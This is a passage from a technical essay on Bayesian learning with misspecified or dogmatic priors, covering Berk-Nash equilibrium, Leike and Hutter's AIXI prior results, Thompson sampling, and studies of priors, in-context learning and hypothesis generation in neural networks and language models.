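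Other replies change the Bayesian framework. Zaffora Blando's survey includes Elga's proposal to drop countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorems depend on this requirement, and without it a Bayesian may doubt her own eventual success. Weatherson would replace single probabilities with ranges, and Huttegger would give up distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) defend Belot against a rejoinder by Cisewski and colleagues. They say the rejoinder attributes to him stronger conditions than he endorses, and they offer what they consider a more compelling version of his argument.

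Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks which questions cause the trouble. For several natural classes of questions that are close to being decidable from finite data, the learner assigns probability 1 to its own success, and success is also typical in the topological sense. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which success is not topologically typical.

The pump controller shows a plainer form of the problem that none of these repairs fixes, because the question is already simple and a list of two hypotheses involves no infinite sum of probabilities. Before the first cycle, the controller assigns probability one to its estimate converging to the true failure rate, and it will still do so after a thousand cycles with a 20% failure rate. It remains certain because its estimate would converge under either hypothesis on its list.

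## When the learner's actions decide what it observes

The pump controllers in the previous sections received a new observation with every cycle, regardless of their beliefs. But an agent that chooses between actions may never take the one that would produce the evidence it lacks. In that case, even a large prior on the true hypothesis may not help.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at every step, for ever. Lever A pays 0.5. Lever B actually pays 0.7, but the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that B is a trap, meaning that the first pull of B pays nothing and ends all reward for ever. The remaining 1 − w goes to the truth. If we measure a plan by its average reward per step, with later steps discounted, pulling A for ever is worth 0.5. Pulling B is worth 0.7 if B is safe and 0 if it is a trap, so the agent tries B only if

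$$(1-w)\times 0.7>0.5,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad w<\tfrac{2}{7}\approx 0.29$$

Now let w be 0.3. The agent pulls A and receives 0.5, which was certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is one, so w stays at 0.3. More pulls of A won't change it, because the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions for A is zero. The agent will therefore never act on the true hypothesis, even though that hypothesis started with a probability of 70%.

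A more patient agent would do the same, because the discount rate doesn't appear in the inequality. The calculation already includes everything the agent would learn by pulling B. The agent avoids B because the trap is permanent. If the bad hypothesis were only that B gives no reward, the agent could return to A after one pull. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would then try B unless it was about 98% sure that B gave no reward.

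Refusing B is right for an agent with good reason to believe there is a 30% chance of a trap. But if the 30% came from a badly chosen prior, the agent can't discover the mistake and loses 0.2 per step forever.

All of this agent's forecasts come true, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees, but the theorem covers only what the agent observes under the policy it follows (a rule that gives an action for every possible history). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make the same point about AIXI, which learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. Game theorists call this kind of situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player acts optimally on beliefs that are right about everything the player observes but may be wrong about the rest. A grain of truth about the whole universe doesn't remove the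 problem. For agents that have one, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence to an approximate *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The lever agent had the truth in its support. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proposed a definition that also covers misspecified agents. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses an action x and then observes a consequence y, which has true probability Q(y|x). Each of its hypotheses θ gives y some other probability, Q_θ(y|x). If the agent takes action x a fraction σ(x) of the time, the average evidence per step for the truth against θ is

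$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This is the usual KL divergence, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the agent takes them. The fractions σ form a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief over hypotheses that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ).

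The agent's actions depend on its belief, which depends on the data those actions produce, so we have to solve for both together. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in K, so the data don't constrain what the agent believes about it. If the truth is in the support, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium.

Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10 and has no costs. Average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so revenue is 68 or 20 and the low price is much better. The monopolist believes that average sales follow a line a − bp, where p is the price. The true line is 42 − 4p, but the monopolist considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The best-fitting line depends on how often the monopolist charges each price:

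| Share of low prices | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Several, such as 37 − 3.5p | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 35 in 36 | 40 − 3.33p | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| All | 40 − 3p | 68 | 100 |

A monopolist who always charged 10 would conclude that 2 was the better price. If he always charged 2, he would predict sales at that price perfectly, but his best-fitting line would give an expected revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so he would switch to 10, which is actually worse. In the only equilibrium, he charges 2 about 35 times in 36. The two prices then look equally good to him, and his sales predictions are wrong at both, even though he keeps collecting data on both.

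He loses only about 2% of his revenue this way, but the same mechanism can do more damage. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect, but her hypotheses leave out regression to the mean. Since she criticises mostly poor performances, the next one is usually better, and she credits the criticism. She also dislikes lying about how good a performance was. If a lie lowers her utility by twice its size, in equilibrium she criticises about 81% of first performances, although only half are below average. She criticises even more if she dislikes lying less.

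### When actions change the state of the world

This definition treats each step as a fresh copy of the same problem, so it has no room for a lever that ends all future reward. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to problems in which the world is in some state s, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The average now runs over pairs of states and actions:

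$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,x} m(s,x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\big)$$

where m(s, x) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action x. As before, the agent must act optimally on its belief, now with future rewards included, and must believe only the best-fitting hypotheses. There is also a third condition, that m is a steady state which the agent's strategy produces in the true world.

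One of their examples is a worker who doesn't realise that firings are more common when jobs are hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all months are good, with a 2% chance of being fired and a 60% chance that an unemployed worker gets an offer. In the other half, the chances are 10% and 20%. A worker who turns down an offer then has a 40% chance of another that month, but one who has just been fired has only a 27% chance, because most firings happen in bad months. The worker uses a single estimate for both situations, and the best fit is between 27% and 40%. She therefore underestimates her chances after turning down an offer and accepts wages that are too low.

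The lever agent that always pulls A also meets all three conditions. Esponda and Pouzo exclude equilibria like this one by defining a *perfect* Berk-Nash equilibrium, which must be the limit of equilibria in which the agent takes every action in every state with at least some small probability. An agent forced to pull B now and then would learn that it yields 0.7, so pulling only A is not a perfect equilibrium. However, they pair this refinement with a condition called full communication, which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a world with a real trap violates that condition.

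### Whether behaviour settles

The definitions describe where learning could stop, but they don't show that it stops there. For the repeated problem, Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The proof adds small random disturbances to the payoffs, so an agent that never deliberately randomises can still produce a mixture such as 35 in 36. They also prove a partial converse. If all the best-fitting hypotheses at an equilibrium predict the same consequences for the actions the agent takes there, and the agent is allowed to make mistakes that shrink to nothing over time, then some prior with full support leads to that equilibrium.

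In Markov decision processes, the first result still holds if the agent is sufficiently impatient. For patient agents, Esponda and Pouzo add a condition they call exhaustive learning, under which the agent expects that no observation from any action would change its belief. The condition is needed because their equilibrium treats the belief as fixed, whereas a real learner knows its belief will change. An agent that foresees what it will learn may reject a plan that looks good under a fixed belief. The lever agent fails the condition because it expects a single pull of B to settle the question, but always pulling A is still an equilibrium in this case.

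Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, made progress on convergence by tracking how often the agent has taken each action. They show that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that fit almost as well as possible given those frequencies, whether or not they converge. After t actions, the next one moves the frequencies by a step of size 1/(t + 1), and for large t their path follows a generalised differential equation. If every solution of that equation converges to the same equilibrium, uniformly over starting points, the frequencies converge to it with probability one.

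This explains how the share of low prices can settle at 35/36 while the monopolist keeps switching between prices. The best-fitting line makes the high price look better whenever the share is above 35/36 and the low price look better whenever it is below, so the monopolist's choices push the share back towards 35/36. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which even the frequencies never converge.

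These theorems need an assumption about hypotheses that give probability zero to events that happen, and Esponda and Pouzo show what can go wrong without it. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. The agent considers only two hypotheses. If it believed the first, that A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, it would choose A. If it believed the second, that both succeed a quarter of the time, it would choose B. No equilibrium exists. But if the agent tries A and sees it succeed once, it becomes certain of the second hypothesis. From then on it chooses B and remains certain that B succeeds a quarter of the time, even though it sees B succeed three quarters of the time.

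### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior doesn't protect an agent from the worst of these errors, even though it gives every computable environment positive probability. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted average reward. For any computable policy π, any universal prior with mixture ξ, and any small positive number ε, there is another universal prior, with mixture ξ′, that can lock the agent into π. If the agent has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ is still above ε, then the only optimal action under ξ′ is to keep following π.

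The proof builds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν switches to a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment keeps some probability through the second term, so this is still a universal prior. The weights don't add up to one, but only their ratio affects the agent's choice. With ε at 0.01, ν has 99% of the total weight. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, which is more than 0.01 by assumption. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values it at less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows π, even if π earns 0.02 and some other policy would earn 1.

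No amount of obedience makes the agent less afraid. If h is any history in which the agent has followed π, then ν(h) = ξ(h), and the posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(\nu\mid h)}{P(\xi\mid h)}=\frac{1/2}{\varepsilon/2}\times\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}=\frac1\varepsilon$$

which is 100 to one at the start and 100 to one for ever. The agent can still learn a great deal about the world along the path that π takes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the proof that makes this easier to see. Each environment gets a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows π and sends it to hell otherwise. Observations shift probability from some environments to others, but they cannot separate an environment from its twin.

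The agent may stop following π if it expects almost no reward from continuing. Similarly, with w at 0.99, the lever agent would try B only if A gave a reward of less than 0.007.

For a pure predictor, this prior would be nearly harmless. By the earlier bound on log loss, switching from ξ to ξ′ adds at most ln(2/ε) nats to its total loss, or 5.3 when ε is 0.01. But the same switch can determine everything an agent does. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within ε of that policy's value in every environment.

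A fair objection is that nobody would choose such a prior except to prove a theorem. An ordinary universal prior gives ν far less weight, because a program for ν has to include a description of π. The theorem therefore shows that AIXI's performance depends on its prior, but it gives no reason to expect that a typical prior would make AIXI dogmatic.

A result by Laurent Orseau, which Leike restates, holds for every agent that maximises expected reward under a prior giving positive probability to all computable environments, so it doesn't depend on a strange prior. Suppose that in one world, staying put gives a reward of 0.5 and exploring brings a long stretch of zero reward. If the agent kept exploring forever, its forecasts of its own reward would converge to the truth, which is close to zero whenever it sets out to explore. But this world's posterior never falls below its prior, say v, so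 the agent always expects at least v/2 from acting optimally. Its forecast can't stay at or above v/2 and also approach zero, so at some point the agent stops exploring. A second world is the same up to that point, but exploring after it leads to the maximum reward. The agent sees the same history there, stays put, and forgoes half of the attainable reward forever. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*.

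### Thompson sampling

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to do this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then draws again.

When w is 0.3, the lever agent has a 70% chance of drawing "B is safe". If it does, it pulls B, receives 0.7 and rules out the trap. When w is 0.99, it draws that hypothesis on average once in 100 draws, but it eventually does so. The posterior now determines how often the agent tests B, whereas maximising expected reward leaves it unused.

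In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that a version of this works for any countable set of environments that contains the true one. Their agent follows each drawn hypothesis for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the discounted future. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, that is 459 steps. The algorithm shrinks the fraction towards zero over time. The agent commits for this long because some plans yield reward only at the end, and an agent that redrew at every step might never complete one.

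The theorem states that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value, from wherever the agent then is, goes to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_t)\big]\to 0$$

where μ is the true environment, π_T is the Thompson sampling policy and h_t is the history so far. The main idea of the proof is that any hypothesis that keeps some posterior probability continues to get its turn. The agent therefore keeps testing the policy that would be best under each of them, and two hypotheses can both survive only if they agree about what those policies lead to. In the end, whichever survivor the agent draws, the policy that is best under it is also nearly best in the true environment.

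The theorem gives no rate, and the wait can be long. With w = 0.99 and a fixed horizon of 459 steps, the lever agent would pull A about 45,000 times on average before trying B.

Judging a policy only "from wherever the agent then is" has a larger weakness. If B were a trap, the Thompson sampler would eventually pull it, and its policy would count as optimal from then on because no policy could earn anything. A stricter standard is *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that average regret per step goes to zero, but only under some conditions on discounting and the assumption that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Exploring everything is therefore dangerous where the agent can't recover.

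Thompson sampling also relies on the grain of truth. The monopolist could draw demand lines from his posterior forever and never draw 42 − 4p, although his estimates would shift with how often he tried each price.

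## What it means for a neural network to have a prior

An auditor could check whether the truth was on the pump controller's or the monopolist's explicit list of hypotheses, but a neural network has no such list. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the outputs fit the training data. Researchers still speak of a network's prior, but they use the word in at least three ways.

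A *prior over functions* describes which input-output functions an architecture and its training method tend to produce. For a trained network that can learn from examples in its prompt, a *prior over tasks* describes how much weight the network's predictions give to each possible task before it sees any examples. A *prior over stated hypotheses* describes how often a language model proposes each explanation when asked to explain something in words. A hypothesis can have substantial weight under one of these priors and almost none under another.

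### Simplicity bias

To measure a prior over functions, we can fill in a network's parameters at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with small networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. If these were all equally likely, 100 million random networks would almost certainly express 100 million different functions. In fact, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f is at most about

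$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures how long a compressed description of the function's output table is. The universal prior has the same shape. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In an ordinary network the two effects cancel, so simple and complex functions get similar shares of the total probability.

Mingard and colleagues weakened neural networks' bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. They trained these networks and ordinary ones on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 labels, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the ordinary networks made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias, even though the weaker bias still gave the simplest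 functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

A function has a likelihood of one if it fits every training label and zero otherwise, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the prior among the functions that fit. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues compared this posterior with the functions that networks reach through ordinary training, and found that it predicted the complexity of those functions well. Training therefore behaves roughly like Bayesian updating on the prior over functions, at least in networks small enough to calculate the posterior in full. The preprint also reports a similar pattern on two standard image datasets, although those networks are too large for the full calculation.

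These small networks can express every function of their inputs, so no function has a prior of exactly zero. But the bias can make a function so unlikely that sampling doesn't find it. In one experiment, 10,000 samples from the ordinary network included no solution with a complexity above about 70, and 10,000 samples from the less biased network included none below that.

The danger is greatest when the truth is a simple rule with rare exceptions. If one input in 10,000 is an exception, a training set of 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of containing none. Without exceptions in the training set, the simple rule and the true function fit it equally well, so which one the network learns depends on the prior. If the exceptions take 20 extra bits to describe and each bit halves the prior, the network is about a million times more likely to learn the simple rule.

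### What a trained model does with a new problem

We learn little about a large trained network by sampling random parameters. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an *inductive-bias probe*, which tests how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of new data. The researcher first chooses a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input. For planets obeying Newton's laws, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then generates many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and briefly trains a separate copy of the network on each. If the network favours functions of the state, the copies' predictions should be similar for inputs in similar states and differ for inputs in different states.

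Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with 109 million parameters, which they had trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. The model explained over 99.99% of the variation in the positions, but they found little sign that it extrapolated from the Newtonian state. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions were poor. They used a formula-search program to find the force law that best fit those predictions, and the law was different for each of five samples of solar systems. One law depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model with access to the true states recovered Newton's law every time.

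Priors offer a natural explanation for this failure. The simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet moved along an ellipse. A model that fits ellipses can predict such orbits as well as one that calculates forces, so more orbits of the same kind would give no evidence for Newton's laws over Kepler's, which describe the ellipses without using the concept of force. The choice between them depends on the prior over functions, and ordinary next-position training does not require that prior to favour Newton's laws.

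Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that modest design changes can alter the outcome. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code, so the codes for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the model's long-run predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because over a short interval the next position depends only on the current one and the one before.

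The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities that could be computed from the network's internal activity with a simple formula, but finding such a quantity does not show that the network would use it on a new task. Their models with longer contexts, which fit ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately, so an engineer who selected for accuracy would have kept them.

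The same kind of gap appears in models trained on the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained several models on sequences of moves, and each model's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The original training rewarded the models only for predicting moves, so it did little to make them distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

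### In-context learning as inference over tasks

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In an influential 2022 proposal, Xie and colleagues described it as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, training gives the model a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt are evidence about which task it faces.

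Suppose we train a network on the records of many pumps and then show it a new record. If half the training pumps failed at a rate of 1% and half at 5%, the best predictor is the original controller with its two hypotheses. If the training rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best forecast of the chance of failure on the next cycle, after k failures in n cycles, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After two failures in ten cycles, the first predictor gives 4.8% and the second gives 25%. After 200 failures in 1,000 cycles, the first gives 5% and the second gives 20.1%. Real training data fall between these two cases, with many tasks but not every possible one, and it isn't obvious which predictor a network will learn from them.

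Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, investigated this with linear regression. Each task was a set of eight coefficients w, and the prompt contained up to 16 examples of inputs x with noisy outputs y. During training, the tasks came from a fixed list of M coefficient sets. The best predictor for that list is a weighted average of the sets on it, with weights

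$$p_i\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is Bayes' rule with an equal prior on each listed task and zero on all others. For entirely new tasks, the best predictor is instead ridge regression, a standard method that here amounts to Bayes' rule with a bell-shaped prior over all possible coefficients.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the first predictor. It behaved as if no other tasks existed and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, further training on the same tasks brought the model closer to the first predictor. Above it, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have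 had a lower training loss. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the prior that matches the training list. The behaviour is still close to Bayesian inference with a wider prior. This departure is fortunate for a learner that may meet a task its designers left out, because the wider prior contains tasks that never occurred in training.

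Later work explains why a network would learn the wider prior when a narrower one fits its training data better. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models training as a competition between a memorising predictor, which has a prior over the training tasks only, and a generalising predictor, which has a prior over all tasks of the same kind. The memorising predictor has a lower loss but is more complex, since it must store every training task. Adding tasks makes it more complex still, while longer training gives its better fit more weight relative to its complexity. At intermediate numbers of tasks, transformers therefore generalise first and memorise later. With three fitted parameters, this account predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of problem.

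Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the same order of events without fitting any parameters. Their training data consist of N documents of T symbols each, from a vocabulary of K symbols. Each document belongs to one of D topics, and a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the symbols. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each symbol so far and rescales, like the second pump formula. To learn it, a network needs only enough data to estimate about K² numbers, however many topics there are. The specialised predictor has to learn D(K − 1) probabilities, and its average excess loss per symbol is about

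$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

for a learner that makes the best possible use of the documents. With 32 symbols and 512 topics, the generalising predictor involves about 1,000 numbers and the specialised one about 16,000, so the network learns to generalise first. Transformers followed the predicted timing closely. They also lost the ability to handle new topics once they had enough data to specialise.

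More data can therefore narrow a prior over tasks. The theory implies that any sufficiently flexible and well-trained network will eventually specialise on a finite list of topics. But Raventós and colleagues saw no such shift above their threshold, even when they trained the smaller model four times as long. Their main model was also trained on thousands of examples for every coefficient in a list of 32,768 tasks, far more than a count of the unknowns would suggest it needed. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since enlarging the smaller transformer raised its threshold.

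*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares idealised predictors and finds that a simple memorising predictor gets worse as the number of training tasks grows, until a generalising one beats it even on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that greater diversity narrows the gap between performance on old and new tasks. As the gap narrowed, one of its two types of learner became less accurate on the old tasks, while the other mainly improved on the new ones.

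The generalising predictor covers more tasks but is the simpler function, so a prior that favours simple functions can give a network a wider prior over tasks. There is no agreed way to divide an ordinary language model's training text into tasks and count them, so we can't say which side of such a threshold the model is on for a given kind of problem.

### Hypotheses proposed in words

When a language model helps with research or fault-finding, it often proposes several explanations for the user or another program to test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) treats each proposal as a sample from an implicit distribution over hypotheses. We can estimate this distribution by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting how often each hypothesis appears, if we can tell when two wordings express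 the same hypothesis.

A hypothesis with a small probability in this distribution usually gets no weight at all. If the model proposes it with probability p each time, and the samples are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a hypothesis comes up on average once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing it. An even chance of seeing it requires about 6,900 samples, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000.

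Suppose that this hypothesis is "the pump fails in 20% of cycles", and that a program scores every hypothesis in the batch by Bayes' rule. If a complete list gave the true rate a prior of one in 10,000 and the 5% rate nearly all the rest, the true rate would become as probable as the 5% rate after about 66 cycles on average. But in 99 batches out of 100, the true rate is missing, so its prior is zero even though the model gives it a small positive probability. If the software always chooses the model's most probable wording, every sample is the same, so taking more doesn't help.

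Changing the prompt can help because the distribution depends on what the model has just read. Sengupta and colleagues show the model a summary of the data and the hypotheses that have passed statistical tests so far. In a study of online debates, the model proposed that arguments persuade people by widening the range of decisions they see as open to them. Earlier results made this hypothesis easier to find, since the model proposed it only after two related ones had passed their tests, one about making concessions and one about presenting a problem as a matter of degree.

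The simplicity bias of neural networks does not guarantee that a language model will propose simple hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. In a real-world version, the simplest answer includes "all rodents are mammals", while a more complicated one states separately that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals. Both explain the observations. The models did well when the categories were simple and one hypothesis was enough. In harder cases, they often gave explanations that fitted the observations but weren't the simplest.

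Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a small network's whole input-output table. A language model's table covers every possible prompt, and a simple rule for producing text may sometimes produce a needlessly complicated explanation, so their result is compatible with a model proposing such explanations. This also means we can't use simplicity bias to predict which explanations a model will propose, and have to sample them instead.

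### Updating when someone supplies the list

A model might rarely propose the right hypothesis but still assign it the right probability when the prompt lists it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests the second ability separately. Its main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models can't rely on remembered facts. The prompt lists eight classes of protein with their prior probabilities, describes how likely each experimental result is for each class, and reports the results so far. The model must give the posterior probability of every class, and the paper compares its answer with the exact posterior using KL divergence.

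The five models tested chose experiments and updated on the results. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, all five did badly. By the end, they gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and with it they came close to the exact posterior. One of them matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

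A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the answer required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, set up the problem correctly but could not run a simulation, and its answers sometimes included made-up simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

They also had models play Twenty Questions, identifying an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model had to list the candidate animals itself, and any animal not on the list had zero probability. The program let the model revise the list after each question, which strict Bayesian updating would not allow. The exact comparison used the model's own likelihoods, so the test measured whether its updates were consistent, not whether its facts about animals were correct. Reasoning helped again, and the best model stayed mostly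 consistent for up to ten questions.

ProteinWorld shows that a model with enough room to calculate can apply Bayes' rule to a given list of classes. Because the correct class is always on the list, ProteinWorld doesn't measure whether an agent would find the right hypothesis in an open-ended task.

### The objection that language models are not Bayesian

It would be misleading to say that language models have priors if they did not update like Bayesians at all. One way to check is to see how their forecasts change after each observation. If a Bayesian learner assumes that the order of pump cycles carries no information (*exchangeability*), its current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

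The pump formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) passes this test. After two failures in ten cycles, it gives a 25% chance of failure on the next cycle. Another failure would raise the forecast to 4/13, or 30.8%, and a success would lower it to 3/13, or 23.1%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × 30.8% + 0.75 × 23.1% = 25%, which equals the current forecast. A learner that expected its forecast to rise on average should already have raised it.

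Falck, Wang and Holmes took this approach in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). According to Filbry and colleagues' summary of the literature, Falck and colleagues found that language models violate exchangeability, and Kossen and colleagues found that the weight of a piece of evidence depends on its position in the prompt. These findings are a serious problem for the simple Bayesian account, because if the same ten cycles lead to different forecasts when we shuffle them, no fixed prior over constant failure rates can explain all the forecasts.

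A Bayesian may have good reason to care about the order of the evidence. If the pump might be wearing out, a recent failure matters more than an old one, and much of the text that language models learn from describes things that change. But any model that predicts text one piece at a time is Bayesian in one sense, whatever it predicts, because it implicitly assigns a probability to every possible sequence and each of its predictions follows from those probabilities by ordinary conditioning. Calling a model Bayesian is therefore only useful if we can write down a prior that predicts what the model will do.

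According to Filbry and colleagues, Chlon and colleagues (2026) defend a narrower claim, that models are Bayesian on average over the possible orders of the evidence, though not for any particular order. A user could therefore shuffle the evidence several times and average the forecasts, but this does not help a model that reads the evidence once and acts on it. The ProteinWorld results are another partial defence, because reasoning models can come close to the exact posterior. However, they calculate it explicitly from a prior in the prompt, so we learn little about any prior they already had.

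The Bayesian description is best supported in small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers can write down the candidate priors and check their predictions. For general-purpose language models, I think it is still a rough guide to particular kinds of behaviour, but the evidence counts against a single prior behind everything a model does. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film being rated above different thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model.

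A model might propose a cracked inlet seal only once in 10,000 attempts, yet calculate the posterior probability of a cracked seal correctly once an engineer adds it to the list of possible causes. The probability a model states in one conversation is therefore weak evidence of what it will assume in another, which makes its beliefs harder to measure.

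## Evidence that language models leave out live hypotheses

Suppose a language model has to find out why a pump keeps failing, and the cause is a cracked inlet seal. The model could fail to fix the pump in several ways, which need different remedies. If it never proposes a cracked seal, the true hypothesis is missing, and more attempts or a different prompt might produce it. If it proposes a cracked seal but rates it far below what the evidence supports, the hypothesis is underweighted, and more evidence could raise its probability. The model might also write in its notes that a cracked seal is the most likely cause, but then order a new motor.

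Most experiments record only what a model writes and does, so "missing" here means that a hypothesis appears nowhere in the model's text. The hypothesis might still have influenced the model's internal calculations.

### Simulated worlds with altered laws

Language models have read a lot about the real laws of physics, so a simulator that replaces those laws can test whether they can find others. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds in which particles mostly move under unusual laws. In one, the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, a steady force pushes every particle in the same direction.

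An agent has up to 16 rounds to work out the law. In each round it can release test particles from positions and at speeds it chooses, and it receives noisy measurements of where they went. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data. At the end it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts motion. It passes if the function's error on new particles is below 10% and a language-model judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10 against a rubric written by experts. Every session opens with a warning that the laws of physics "may differ from those in our own" universe, so the agent has an explicit reason to look beyond the familiar laws.

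Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each of 22 worlds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 22% and 36%. No other model passed more than two worlds in five attempts, and four passed none.

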